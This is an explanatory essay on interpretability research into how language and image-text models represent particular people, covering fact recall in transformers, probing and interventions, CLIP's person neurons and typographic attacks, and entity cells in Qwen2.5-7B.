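# How neural networks represent particular people and the users they talk to

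## What it means for a network to represent a particular person

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts example by example. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody writes facts about people into such a model, yet it can correctly complete a sentence about a president's birthplace, and a chat assistant built on it will adapt its answers to the user. The network's internal state must therefore vary with the person being discussed or the user. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, want to know whether anything in that state stands for one particular person.

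Interest in how networks represent particular people comes partly from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Some proposals would have a system serve a particular human by using its own concept of that person. These proposals assume that the system has such a concept and that an objective could be defined in terms of it.

How a language model can represent a person depends on how much its training data contain about them. Barack Obama appears many thousands of times in the text that language models learn from, so training has had many opportunities to store facts about him in the weights. Joan Tarrant, an invented example, is fifty-eight, repairs bicycles in Hull, and asks a chat assistant to help with a letter to her landlord about a leaking roof. The training data contain nothing about her, so the model has to build its representation of her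 from her messages during the conversation. Its user model (everything a chat model's activations encode about the person it is talking to) starts out almost empty.

### One sentence on its way through a transformer

A neuron, or unit, is one numbered component of a network layer. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes on a single number, its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, gives an example in which the incoming values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has an activation of about 0.67. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a negative sum, which the network in the example turns into an activation of zero. Different inputs would give different activations. Researchers also use "activation" for the list of numbers that a layer produces.

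Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. If each word in "Barack Obama was born in" is one token, the model keeps five running vectors, one per position, which together form the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. If x is the vector at one position before a layer, the vector after the layer is x + a + m, where a is the output of attention, which carries information between positions, and m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Most of the neurons that matter for representing people are in the MLPs. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

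Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small and old by present standards, process sentences of this form. For each model, they used about 1,200 factual sentences that it completed correctly. In their account, the process begins at "Obama", the last token of the name and the first position where the network has access to both words. There the early MLP blocks add a lot of associated information to the vector. To see this information, the researchers converted such vectors back into vocabulary. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top words from the vector in layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the fifty top-ranked tokens for a subject also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject.

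Meanwhile, information about which fact is needed moves from the words "was born in" to the final position. In later layers, attention at the final position uses this information to extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Obama", and the model predicts a birthplace. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. They observed the extraction step in roughly 70 per cent of predictions, so the rest must work in some other way.

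The network processes Joan's name in the same way, but its early layers have no stored facts about her to add, beyond what the name itself suggests. Information about the roof, the landlord and the bicycles can reach the relevant position only through attention to her earlier words.

A property can correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a fixed vector in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this picture of directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason to look beyond single neurons. A popular hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. Inside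 an MLP block, a nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron may have its own meaning. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, so a concept may lie along any direction in it.

To separate the concepts that neurons share, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. Each entry, or latent, has a direction and an activation, which is zero on most inputs. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so people or automated pipelines infer what a latent stands for from the texts on which it is most active. A latent is labelled "Barack Obama" because those texts seemed to be about him. The label is a hypothesis,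 and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features SAEs extract may play no causal part in the model.

### What different experiments can show

The word "representation" covers weaker and stronger claims. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares its meanings across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. In the weakest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, as heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that a later process could read, and usually both. The strictest sense requires that a later process does read it and that behaviour depends on the result. Experiments on how networks represent people can be grouped by roughly the same distinctions.

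In the simplest experiment, researchers run many inputs through the network and search for a neuron or latent that is active when Obama comes up and inactive otherwise. If they find one, it carries information about him, at least for the inputs they tried, but what it represents is still an open question. Baker and colleagues describe cells in the visual cortex that respond where a bright patch meets a dark one. On this evidence alone, such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. Similarly, a neuron that fires for Obama could track the man, the letters of his name, the office he held or American politics around 2008. Testing more varied inputs narrows the options, and a photograph or a nickname is more useful than another sentence with the same structure.

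A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a user's age, from a network's activations. They collect conversations with users whose age they know, record the activations at some layer, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates younger users from older ones. If the probe does well on new conversations, the activations contain information about age in a form simple enough for a later layer to extract.

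A probe can score well by memorising its labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts an experiment by Voita and Titov in which probes scored 97.5 per cent on a real linguistic task and 91.9 per cent on a control task with randomly assigned labels. The tasks differed much more in how much description they needed, with 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires a probe to beat the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the texts. If Joan mentions her pension, for example, a classifier that only counts words can guess her age group without any help from the model.

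Even when a probe scores far above the baseline, the model may not use the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces this problem to a disconnect between the probe and the model. Researchers fit the probe separately, and its accuracy depends on the activations and the probe itself, not on what the model's later layers do. Activations contain leftovers from earlier processing, as well as properties that only correlate with something the model needs. For example, Joan's spelling might leave a trace of her schooling in the residual stream, but the model might write the same letter to her landlord if that trace were removed.

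*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) illustrates this gap between reading and use by comparing two models that handle both images and text. Probes could read spatial information in both. In Chameleon-7B, an intervention along a single direction had a selectively spatial effect of 33.2 percentage points. In the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, the same test gave −7.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Removing a block of sixteen directions mainly damaged performance on the control items. The spatial information was present in BAGEL, but it was entangled with the model's general capacities, and nobody had found a way to intervene on it selectively.

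Interventions directly test whether a network uses a representation. In ablation, researchers remove or reverse a component's activation and check what the model can no longer do. In one image classifier that Feucht and Bau describe, silencing a single unit that responded to snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. In steering, researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs and watch for a change in its output. If adding an "older user" direction makes the assistant explain online forms more slowly, some later part of the model is sensitive to that direction.

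Interventions can also mislead. An ablation may change nothing even though the model uses the information, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a redundant copy or another route can preserve the behaviour. An ablation that changes a great deal may have damaged neighbouring concepts along with the target. Ablations therefore need controls, such as removing the same number of randomly chosen directions or checking that facts about other people survive. Steering can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. I would most trust a claim about how a model represents a person when selective response and intervention point to the same component.

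Philosophers have added the condition that a representation must be capable of error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as a representation of a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 version of these criteria but drops the last one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Even if the definition doesn't require it, the possibility of error is important when the thing represented is a person. If a model represents Joan as a thirty-year-old man, we would still like to say that its mistake is about her.

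### Stable, individuated, usable as a pointer

Three questions apply to any candidate representation of Obama or Joan. Is it stable, meaning it stays the same across wordings, turns of a conversation, further training and retrained copies of the model? Is it individuated, meaning it picks out one person rather than a type of person or a cluster of associated things? Could another mechanism, such as an objective, use it as a pointer to that person?

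In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched language models for entity cells, single neurons that respond consistently to one entity (anything with a proper name) and help the model recall facts about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found the same neuron, number 10941 in layer 2, for most spellings and phrasings of Obama's name, which makes it a good candidate for a consistent representation of him. A direction would fail this test of consistency if it tracked Joan's age while she wrote about her pension but lost it when she turned to the roof. Retraining also causes failures. Barez and colleagues note that a probe fitted to one checkpoint, a saved stage of a model's training, works less well on another because the directions can drift.

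Testing for individuation requires a comparison with other people. Yona and colleagues reversed and amplified the activation of the Obama neuron by multiplying it by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from a baseline of 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Trump is a sensible control because he is also an American president, but this comparison doesn't rule out that recall of facts about Michelle Obama or Joe Biden would also have fallen. A latent for self-employed women in their fifties would fail this test. It might respond to every message Joan sends and predict a good deal about her, but it would respond the same way if any of thousands of similar women took over the keyboard.

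To count as a pointer, a representation must also be something that another part of the system can use to get to the person. Yona and colleagues tested something close to this. They wrote questions with the placeholder X instead of a name, such as a question about the spouse of X, set the vector at that position to an average for entities, and switched on one entity cell. For many entities, the network then produced correct facts about the one whose cell they had activated, though the question didn't name it. Later layers had evidently used a single neuron to identify the entity. A direction that a probe can read but that no intervention can make the network use does not meet this requirement, however accurate the probe is.

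A pointer to a person must meet a stricter requirement in an objective than in retrieving facts. If a system's objective is to do what Joan wants, the pointer must keep referring to Joan even when the system's beliefs about her change or are false. Suppose the system's model of Joan consists only of guesses that the user is male, thirty and a tenant in Hull. An objective that referred to whoever best fits those guesses would refer to someone other than Joan.

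## Person neurons in the image-text model CLIP

Neuroscientists argued about whether a single cell could represent one person long before anyone looked for one in an artificial network. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021) traces the idea to the 1960s, when Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin made similar proposals at almost the same time. Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to the sight of a familiar person, such as one's grandmother, and these hypothetical cells are still called "grandmother cells". In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported neurons for Donald Trump, Jesus and Spider-Man in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They presented these neurons as a counterpart to cells that other researchers had found in the human brain.

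### Cells that respond to one celebrity

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the electrode tips can pick up the firing of individual cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded this way from the medial temporal lobes of eight patients, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture made a cell fire, they returned, within a few hours if possible, with three to eight different pictures of the same subject.

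One cell fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and gave no significant response to the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not fire for pictures of Catwoman that showed someone else. A face and a string of letters share no obvious visual features, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues took such responses as evidence of an abstract representation of identity.

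Cells like these were rare. Of the 993 signals the team recorded, 343 came from single cells and the rest from small groups of cells that the team could not separate. Only 132 signals responded to any picture. Of these, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject, which was a person in 38 cases. Just eight responded to both a subject and its written name. In a newer experiment, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), only 86 of 314 selective signals also responded to the written name of whatever was in their preferred picture.

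In the 2005 recordings, one patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A group of cells in this patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". Their firing matched what the patient believed the picture showed. Some philosophers hold that something is a representation only if it can be wrong, and these cells come close to meeting that condition.

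Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless denied that they had found grandmother cells. Some of their cells responded to more than one person or object, and in half an hour with a patient they could test only a tiny part of what that patient could recognise. If each cell responded to exactly one of the many thousands of things a person knows, they would also have had very little chance of finding it with a hundred pictures. They did find a cell that responded to Aniston, which suggests that it responded to other subjects too. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) report estimates based on this kind of reasoning in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. Of roughly a billion neurons in the region, fewer than a million would help represent any one concept, and each neuron would help represent 50 to 150 concepts. Both numbers are upper bounds, partly because the experimenters chose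 pictures that were personally relevant to the patients.

Researchers still argue over the label "grandmother cell." Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats grandmother cells as an idea that never succeeded and contrasts them with sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each thing. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* (2020) objects that researchers have defined both grandmother cells and the newer "concept cells" as responding to one subject across the senses, so any argument against one counts against the other. Much of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that each person has a single cell with the claim that a single cell's firing can be enough to identify the person. The recordings give some support to the second claim and almost none to the first.

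When one of these cells responds to more than one subject, the subjects are often related. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013) describes a cell that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) discusses a cell that responded to Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. A cell for a category, such as actors in *Friends*, would have responded to everyone in it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga therefore attribute these responses to the patient's own experience, and they cite experiments in which pairing two pictures made a cell respond to both within hours. In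 their account, a concept cell points to details about the person that are stored elsewhere in the brain and holds none itself.

In 2025, Cao and colleagues proposed a different explanation for such pairings, that some of these cells track visual features shared by similar faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold for counting a response. They also argue that the responses came too late, at 438 milliseconds, to be part of visual perception. Quian Quiroga led the original work, so he is not a neutral judge, but the look of a face does not easily explain the cells that respond to written names.

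### How CLIP learns who is in a picture

Four years before the CLIP study, *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) reported a neuron for Halle Berry in a different artificial network, which received images together with text. Neuron 326 activated more strongly for inputs about Berry than for others in nearly all test cases, and the network had further neurons for George Bush, Colin Powell and Gerhard Schröder. The network's design favored sparse activity, whereas CLIP's did not, and CLIP learned from a very broad collection of material.

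CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training uses batches of captioned images from the internet and adjusts the weights so that each image's vector fits its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph afterwards, a user writes several candidate captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a piggy bank", and picks the one whose vector fits best. Nobody labels the people in the pictures, but captions on the internet contain many names, and a network that can't distinguish one politician at a lectern from another will often match a photograph to the wrong caption.

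Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, close to the point where the network condenses a picture into its final vector. They worked mainly with a mid-sized version, RN50-x4. They began with three methods:

- In feature visualisation, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an image to make one neuron's activation as high as possible. Neurons that respond to several kinds of picture tend to produce a muddle, so the team added a term that steered the result towards a theme, such as faces or text.
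- They collected the images from a large dataset that activated the neuron most.
- They turned English words into images and looked for the words that activated the neuron most. The image network has no other access to language, so when Goh and colleagues describe a neuron as responding to text, they mean text visible in a picture.

The researchers judged 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable (95 per cent confidence interval: 64 to 88 per cent). Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense individually. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. The sample covered neurons for weather, colours, art styles, brands and other things, so these figures don't show how many neurons are about people.

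The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings, spiders and the written word "spider". It also responds to the name of Spider-Man's alter ego, Peter Parker, and to heroes and villains from the films. For comparison, a face neuron in an older vision model, Inception v1, responds to human faces in general but not significantly to drawn faces or text. The Jesus neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name, and feature visualisation of it produces a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. The Hitler neuron responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols and historical documents, as well as more loosely related things such as German food.

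### The Trump neuron

All three methods focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron might respond most strongly to Trump but moderately to something quite different, and moderate responses make up most of its activity. Goh and colleagues therefore divided the Trump neuron's full activation range into equal intervals and sampled images from each. One of the researchers sorted about 650 images into categories by hand without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

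The researchers expressed activation in standard deviations from zero. Neurons produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve would, so an activation of 30 standard deviations is unusual but plausible. Above that level, more than 90 per cent of the images were related to Trump. "Related" is meant broadly here, because the neuron responds to caricatures, effigies, "Make America Great Again" hats and references to the border wall as well as to Trump himself. At lower levels, it also responds to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

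Images that pushed the neuron's activation below zero included pictures of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The labelled set contained only four images related to Black or gay rights, so the team ran a follow-up test with the first ten results of image searches for "black rights" and for "gay rights". These reliably produced activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols, such as photographs of King, had a stronger effect than general ones, such as a group of teenagers with raised fists. The negative responses show which inputs oppose the neuron's pattern, but the network sets negative values to zero before passing them on, so later steps don't receive them from this neuron.

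Sampling images by activation level shows how many strong responses are about Trump, but it gives little idea of how many pictures of Trump produce a strong response, because those that activate the neuron weakly would be lost among the enormous number of other images near zero. Goh and colleagues therefore searched for photographs of eleven well-known people "giving a speech at a microphone" and removed any that did not clearly show the person's face. The similar settings made the person the main difference between the sets of photographs. The neuron's response roughly followed an informal sense of how closely each person was associated with Trump.

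These experiments concern what activates the neuron. To study how the model uses its neurons, the team approximated the fit between an image and a caption as

xᵀWt / (|x| |t|),

where x lists the activations of the neurons in the penultimate layer, t is the caption's vector, W is a fixed matrix, and |x| and |t| are the lengths of the two vectors. For a given caption, Wt assigns a weight to every neuron, so the researchers could see which neurons raise the caption's score. They tested this approximation on emotion words. After finding the neuron with the largest weight for a word, they artificially increased its activation while the network processed a blank image, and the word's score rose. The evidence for person neurons consists mostly of responses to different images. That evidence is unusually detailed, but it falls short of the combination of selective response and intervention that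 would show the model using a neuron to identify Trump.

### Who gets a neuron

Goh and colleagues found that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for the vast majority of people it recognises. It represents them with combinations of neurons, many of which respond to related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron also responds to Pence, though less strongly, and helps represent him. Jennifer Aniston, the most famous example from the recordings of human neurons, has no neuron of her own in CLIP, but a neuron for *Friends* responds to her.

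Which people get a neuron is partly a matter of chance, and seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them. Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in all four CLIP models they examined. OpenAI had collected the data in 2019, and the team thinks data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too. Some neurons in these models responded weakly to her, but each responded more strongly to something else.

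CLIP would have even less information for identifying Joan Tarrant, the bicycle repairer from Hull, from a photograph. It has neurons for age, gender and facial features such as moustaches, and a combination of them could describe her fairly well, but it would also describe many other women of her age.

Even a neuron dedicated to one person also responds to associated people and things. The Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and the Trump neuron responds to Pence. Goh and colleagues describe person neurons as a "landscape of person-associations" in which the person is the tallest peak. A high threshold on the Trump neuron would exclude most of these associations but still admit a campaign hat, and a moderate activation could come from a poor picture of Trump or a good one of an associate. For this reason, the researchers avoid the term "grandmother neuron". They also worry that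 "concept neuron" would encourage people to read too much into the results, and prefer to see these neurons as visual versions of topic features. On that view, the Trump neuron's activation measures how much a picture has to do with Trump, and his presence in the picture is only the strongest evidence of that connection.

The human cells also have associations, but of a different kind. The Aniston cell responded to one co-star and not to the others, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute to the patient's personal history. CLIP's associations come from millions of captions, so they reflect what the public connects with a person. Feucht and Bau also question the analogy because CLIP's training objective rewards it for mapping pictures to the sort of meaning that captions express. Abstract features are therefore to be expected, though it is surprising that some are concentrated in single neurons.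 Feucht finds it a little odd to compare these neurons with "Halle Berry" cells, which are themselves contentious. She notes that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has since come to doubt that line of work.

CLIP may represent something without having a dedicated neuron for it. OpenAI's summary of the research gives the example of San Francisco. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken there, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood, but the team could not find a San Francisco neuron. The city also didn't seem to break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city". The team suspects that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated structure. The same could be true of a person whom CLIP recognises reliably but for whom researchers have found no neuron.

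### Typographic attacks

Because these neurons respond to written words as well as to objects, Goh and colleagues tested whether handwritten labels could fool CLIP. They put wrong labels on household objects, which often changed how the model classified the objects. They call this a typographic attack. It requires only pen and paper, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually require a program to compute a pattern of altered pixels.

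To measure the effect, the team pasted a word onto photographs in eight fixed places. The model classified a photograph of a chihuahua correctly, but labelled it "pizza" with a probability of 83.7 per cent once the word "pizza" covered parts of it. Over 1,000 test images, the word "trash" led the model to choose "waste container" 95.4 per cent of the time, and "shark" led it to choose "great white shark" 62.2 per cent of the time. A string of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4 per cent of the time. The team chose dollar signs because a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs and to words such as "cheap". In each case, the text changed only about 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels.

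These attacks targeted objects, but the weakness should extend to people. Person neurons respond to a person's written name, so a stranger holding a sign that reads "Trump" would give the Trump neuron some of the input it normally gets from his face. Responding to names helps a neuron represent a person across different media, but makes it less reliable for telling whether that person is actually in the picture. The Halle Berry cell responded to her name too, but the patient could presumably still tell her name from the actress herself because other cells carried that information. CLIP's image network also responds to many other features of the picture, but the attacks show that text can override them in its final choice.

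### Later work on vision-language models

Many newer systems connect an image network to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. Researchers who look for concepts in these image networks have largely moved from single neurons to SAE latents. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares the images that most strongly activate each. The neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, while the latents capture attributes such as blond hair, a land or water background, and the presence of text. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports 140 concepts that passed its validation in one SAE, including smiles, groups of three, Ireland and Germany. Its method names latents by matching them to candidate words in the space that CLIP's images and text share. A latent can get a person's name only if that name is among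 the candidates, so a latent for a person could go unnoticed if the list is short and contains only ordinary words.

This work focuses mainly on attributes that many people share. A latent for blond hair would help to describe Trump, but it would also respond to Aniston. No study appears to have followed up Goh and colleagues' work on the Trump neuron by tracking a single person's latent across its whole range of activation, with associates and rivals as controls. Cleaner latents might separate Trump from Pence, which the neuron could not do. They might also divide Trump into several latents, such as one for his face and another for his rallies.

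The understanding of typographic attacks has changed more. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) scores each latent on how much of its activation comes from the part of the picture that contains text, and on how coherent a group its most activating images form. Some latents respond to text wherever it appears, including on product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, even when the pictures otherwise have little in common. Others respond to coherent groups of objects, and their activation comes from the objects themselves. The same division appears in the image networks of three newer vision-language models. If reading text and recognizing objects depend on different latents, it may be possible to suppress reading while the model runs and keep object recognition.

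This is compatible with the earlier finding of neurons that respond to both a person's face and their name. Goh and colleagues had already noticed a few neurons in CLIP that tracked spelling. The examples in the 2026 paper also come from the extremes of its two measures, so latents in between could respond to both. A latent that responds to any lettering doesn't distinguish "Trump" from "Pence", so something else in the network must represent which name it is.

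Other recent work tests recognition by a model's answers. In a pilot experiment for *VLMs Need Words* (2026), researchers showed the vision-language model InternVL3.5-14B four photographs each of several celebrities and asked it to name them. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, but Cristiano Ronaldo only once and Lionel Messi never, twice mistaking him for Ronaldo. Messi is also famous, so fame alone doesn't explain the result. The test can't show whether the image network failed to distinguish the faces or the language model failed to turn the difference into a name.

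*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) offers a way to separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. The researchers first check whether the model can identify the subject of a picture. If it can, but it answers a factual question about the subject wrongly, they repeat the question with the subject's name included. A correct answer then suggests that the model could reach the fact from the name but not from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, they count the fact as unknown, though the paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the fact is missing from the weights.

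A model could thus recognise Obama in a photograph and know where he was born, yet fail to connect the two. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) looks for the neurons involved in such connections. It triggers the same knowledge about an entity with text, an image and both together, ranks the neurons in the language-model part of the system by how much they contribute in each case, and compares the top 50, 100 or 1,000 from each ranking. If Obama's photograph and written name led to the same facts through the same neurons, they would be good candidates for a representation of him that doesn't depend on the medium. Separate sets would mean that the model reaches those facts by one route from his face and another from his name. Yona and colleagues found entity cells for both Obama and Trump in Qwen2.5-7B, but that model accepts only text, so their experiments can't show whether a face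 would activate the same cells.

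## Single neurons that give a language model access to one person

The evidence for person neurons in CLIP came mostly from the pictures that activate them. Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask a model a factual question about a person, change the activation of one neuron and see whether the answer changes. Yona and colleagues tested entity cells this way. By then, other researchers had spent several years working out where a model looks up facts about a named subject.

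### Where a model looks up facts about a subject

In *Entities as Experts*, Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020) designed a language model with a separate memory for each entity, which the model retrieved when the entity came up in a text. It answered trivia questions better than a transformer with ten times as many parameters. Ordinary language models have no built-in memory for each entity, so training can put facts anywhere in the weights.

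Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for those facts in GPT-2 XL with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers store all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one stored activation, and measure how much this raises the probability of "Seattle".

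Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once when they trace MLPs, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains, so these results identify a region of the network rather than an exact layer.

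Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. They tested this by writing new facts into one MLP. They treated its second weight matrix, W, as a table of keys and values, so that

Wk ≈ v,

where k is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject's name produces, and v is the vector that encodes what the model recalls. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they averaged k over 50 random lead-ins to the name, searched for a v that made the model answer "Paris", and changed W so that Wk = v with as little disturbance to other facts as possible. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, edited models gave the inserted answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

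*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar structure in GPT-J. It also found that attention in the earliest layers had a strong effect at the last token of the name, probably because the model was assembling the name from its parts. Geva and colleagues then focused on earlier MLPs. In GPT-2, cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers removed about 88 per cent of the subject-related words that they could read from the vector at the name, while cancelling attention removed less than 30 per cent. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which they cited, found that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the places where tracing seems to locate it, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stores the fact at the edited location.

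Meng and colleagues describe the key for a subject as a pattern across all the neurons of a layer. Dai and colleagues had meanwhile looked at individual neurons. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) describes their "knowledge neurons", whose activation rises the more strongly the model expresses a particular fact. Dai and colleagues found these neurons by wording the same fact in different ways. A neuron that responds to every phrasing of "Obama was born in Hawaii" may stand for that fact, but it wouldn't necessarily be active for a question about his wife. Yona and colleagues instead kept the entity fixed and varied the fact.

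### How to find an entity cell

They used short prompts that combine the entity's name with one of 100 attributes, such as its origin, role or location. One example is "The origin of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron in the model. Some neurons are much more active than others whatever the text is about, so the researchers also ran 399 generic prompts to find each neuron's usual mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then converted each activation a into a standardised activation,

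z = (a − μ) / σ,

which measures how far the neuron is from its usual level. Across the prompts about one entity, each neuron's stability score is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

Both formulas also include a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell. With invented activations for three neurons on two prompts about Obama, the score works out as follows:

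| Neuron | z, first prompt | z, second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 12.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Neuron B is as active as A on average, but its activation depends heavily on which attribute the prompt mentions. Neuron C is as steady as A relative to its mean, but it barely responds. Neuron A scores highest because its activation is both strong and steady.

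The formula doesn't compare Obama with anyone else, so a neuron that responded equally to every American president would score as highly as one that responded only to him. The formula also ranks some neuron first for any name. If the researchers had entered Joan Tarrant, the bicycle repairer from Hull who doesn't appear in the model's training data, the top neuron might have been one that responds to "Joan".

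Chance can also affect the ranking. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity for this step, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. A neuron that happened to have values of 4.00 and 4.01 would score more than 3,000, well above neuron A, and there are more than half a million candidate neurons for each name. Flukes of this kind should be scattered across all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers studied most closely, but for 99 per cent of the entities the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5.

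The researchers tested seven models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on 200 popular entities. They began with countries, cities and widely known people, then filled the list with the most popular entities in PopQA, a set of questions and answers built from Wikidata. Only 48 of the 200 count as people, and these include Thor, Krishna and King Arthur.

### Suppressing a cell

For Obama, this method picked out neuron 10941 in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, but its recall about Trump barely changed. On their scale, 1.0 is normal recall, and the baseline comes from asking the same questions with unfamiliar names. The model still wrote fluently, so the intervention had not simply broken it.

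A multiplier of −3 reverses the neuron's usual contribution and triples it, whereas a multiplier of 0 would only remove it. The result therefore shows that later layers are very sensitive to this neuron's output, but the model might still recall Obama reasonably well if the contribution were only removed.

The researchers then applied the same test to all 200 candidates, looking for a substantial loss of recall about the matched entity without general damage to the model, and 131 passed. Candidates matched to people passed less often (26 of 48, or 54 per cent) than the others (105 of 152, or 69 per cent). Nine of the 26 are matched to gods, such as Thor and Krishna, or to single words that could refer to many people, such as Peter, Paul and Prince. The candidates for Abraham Lincoln, Edgar Allan Poe and Michael Jackson passed, but those for George Washington, Mark Twain and Elizabeth II did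 not.

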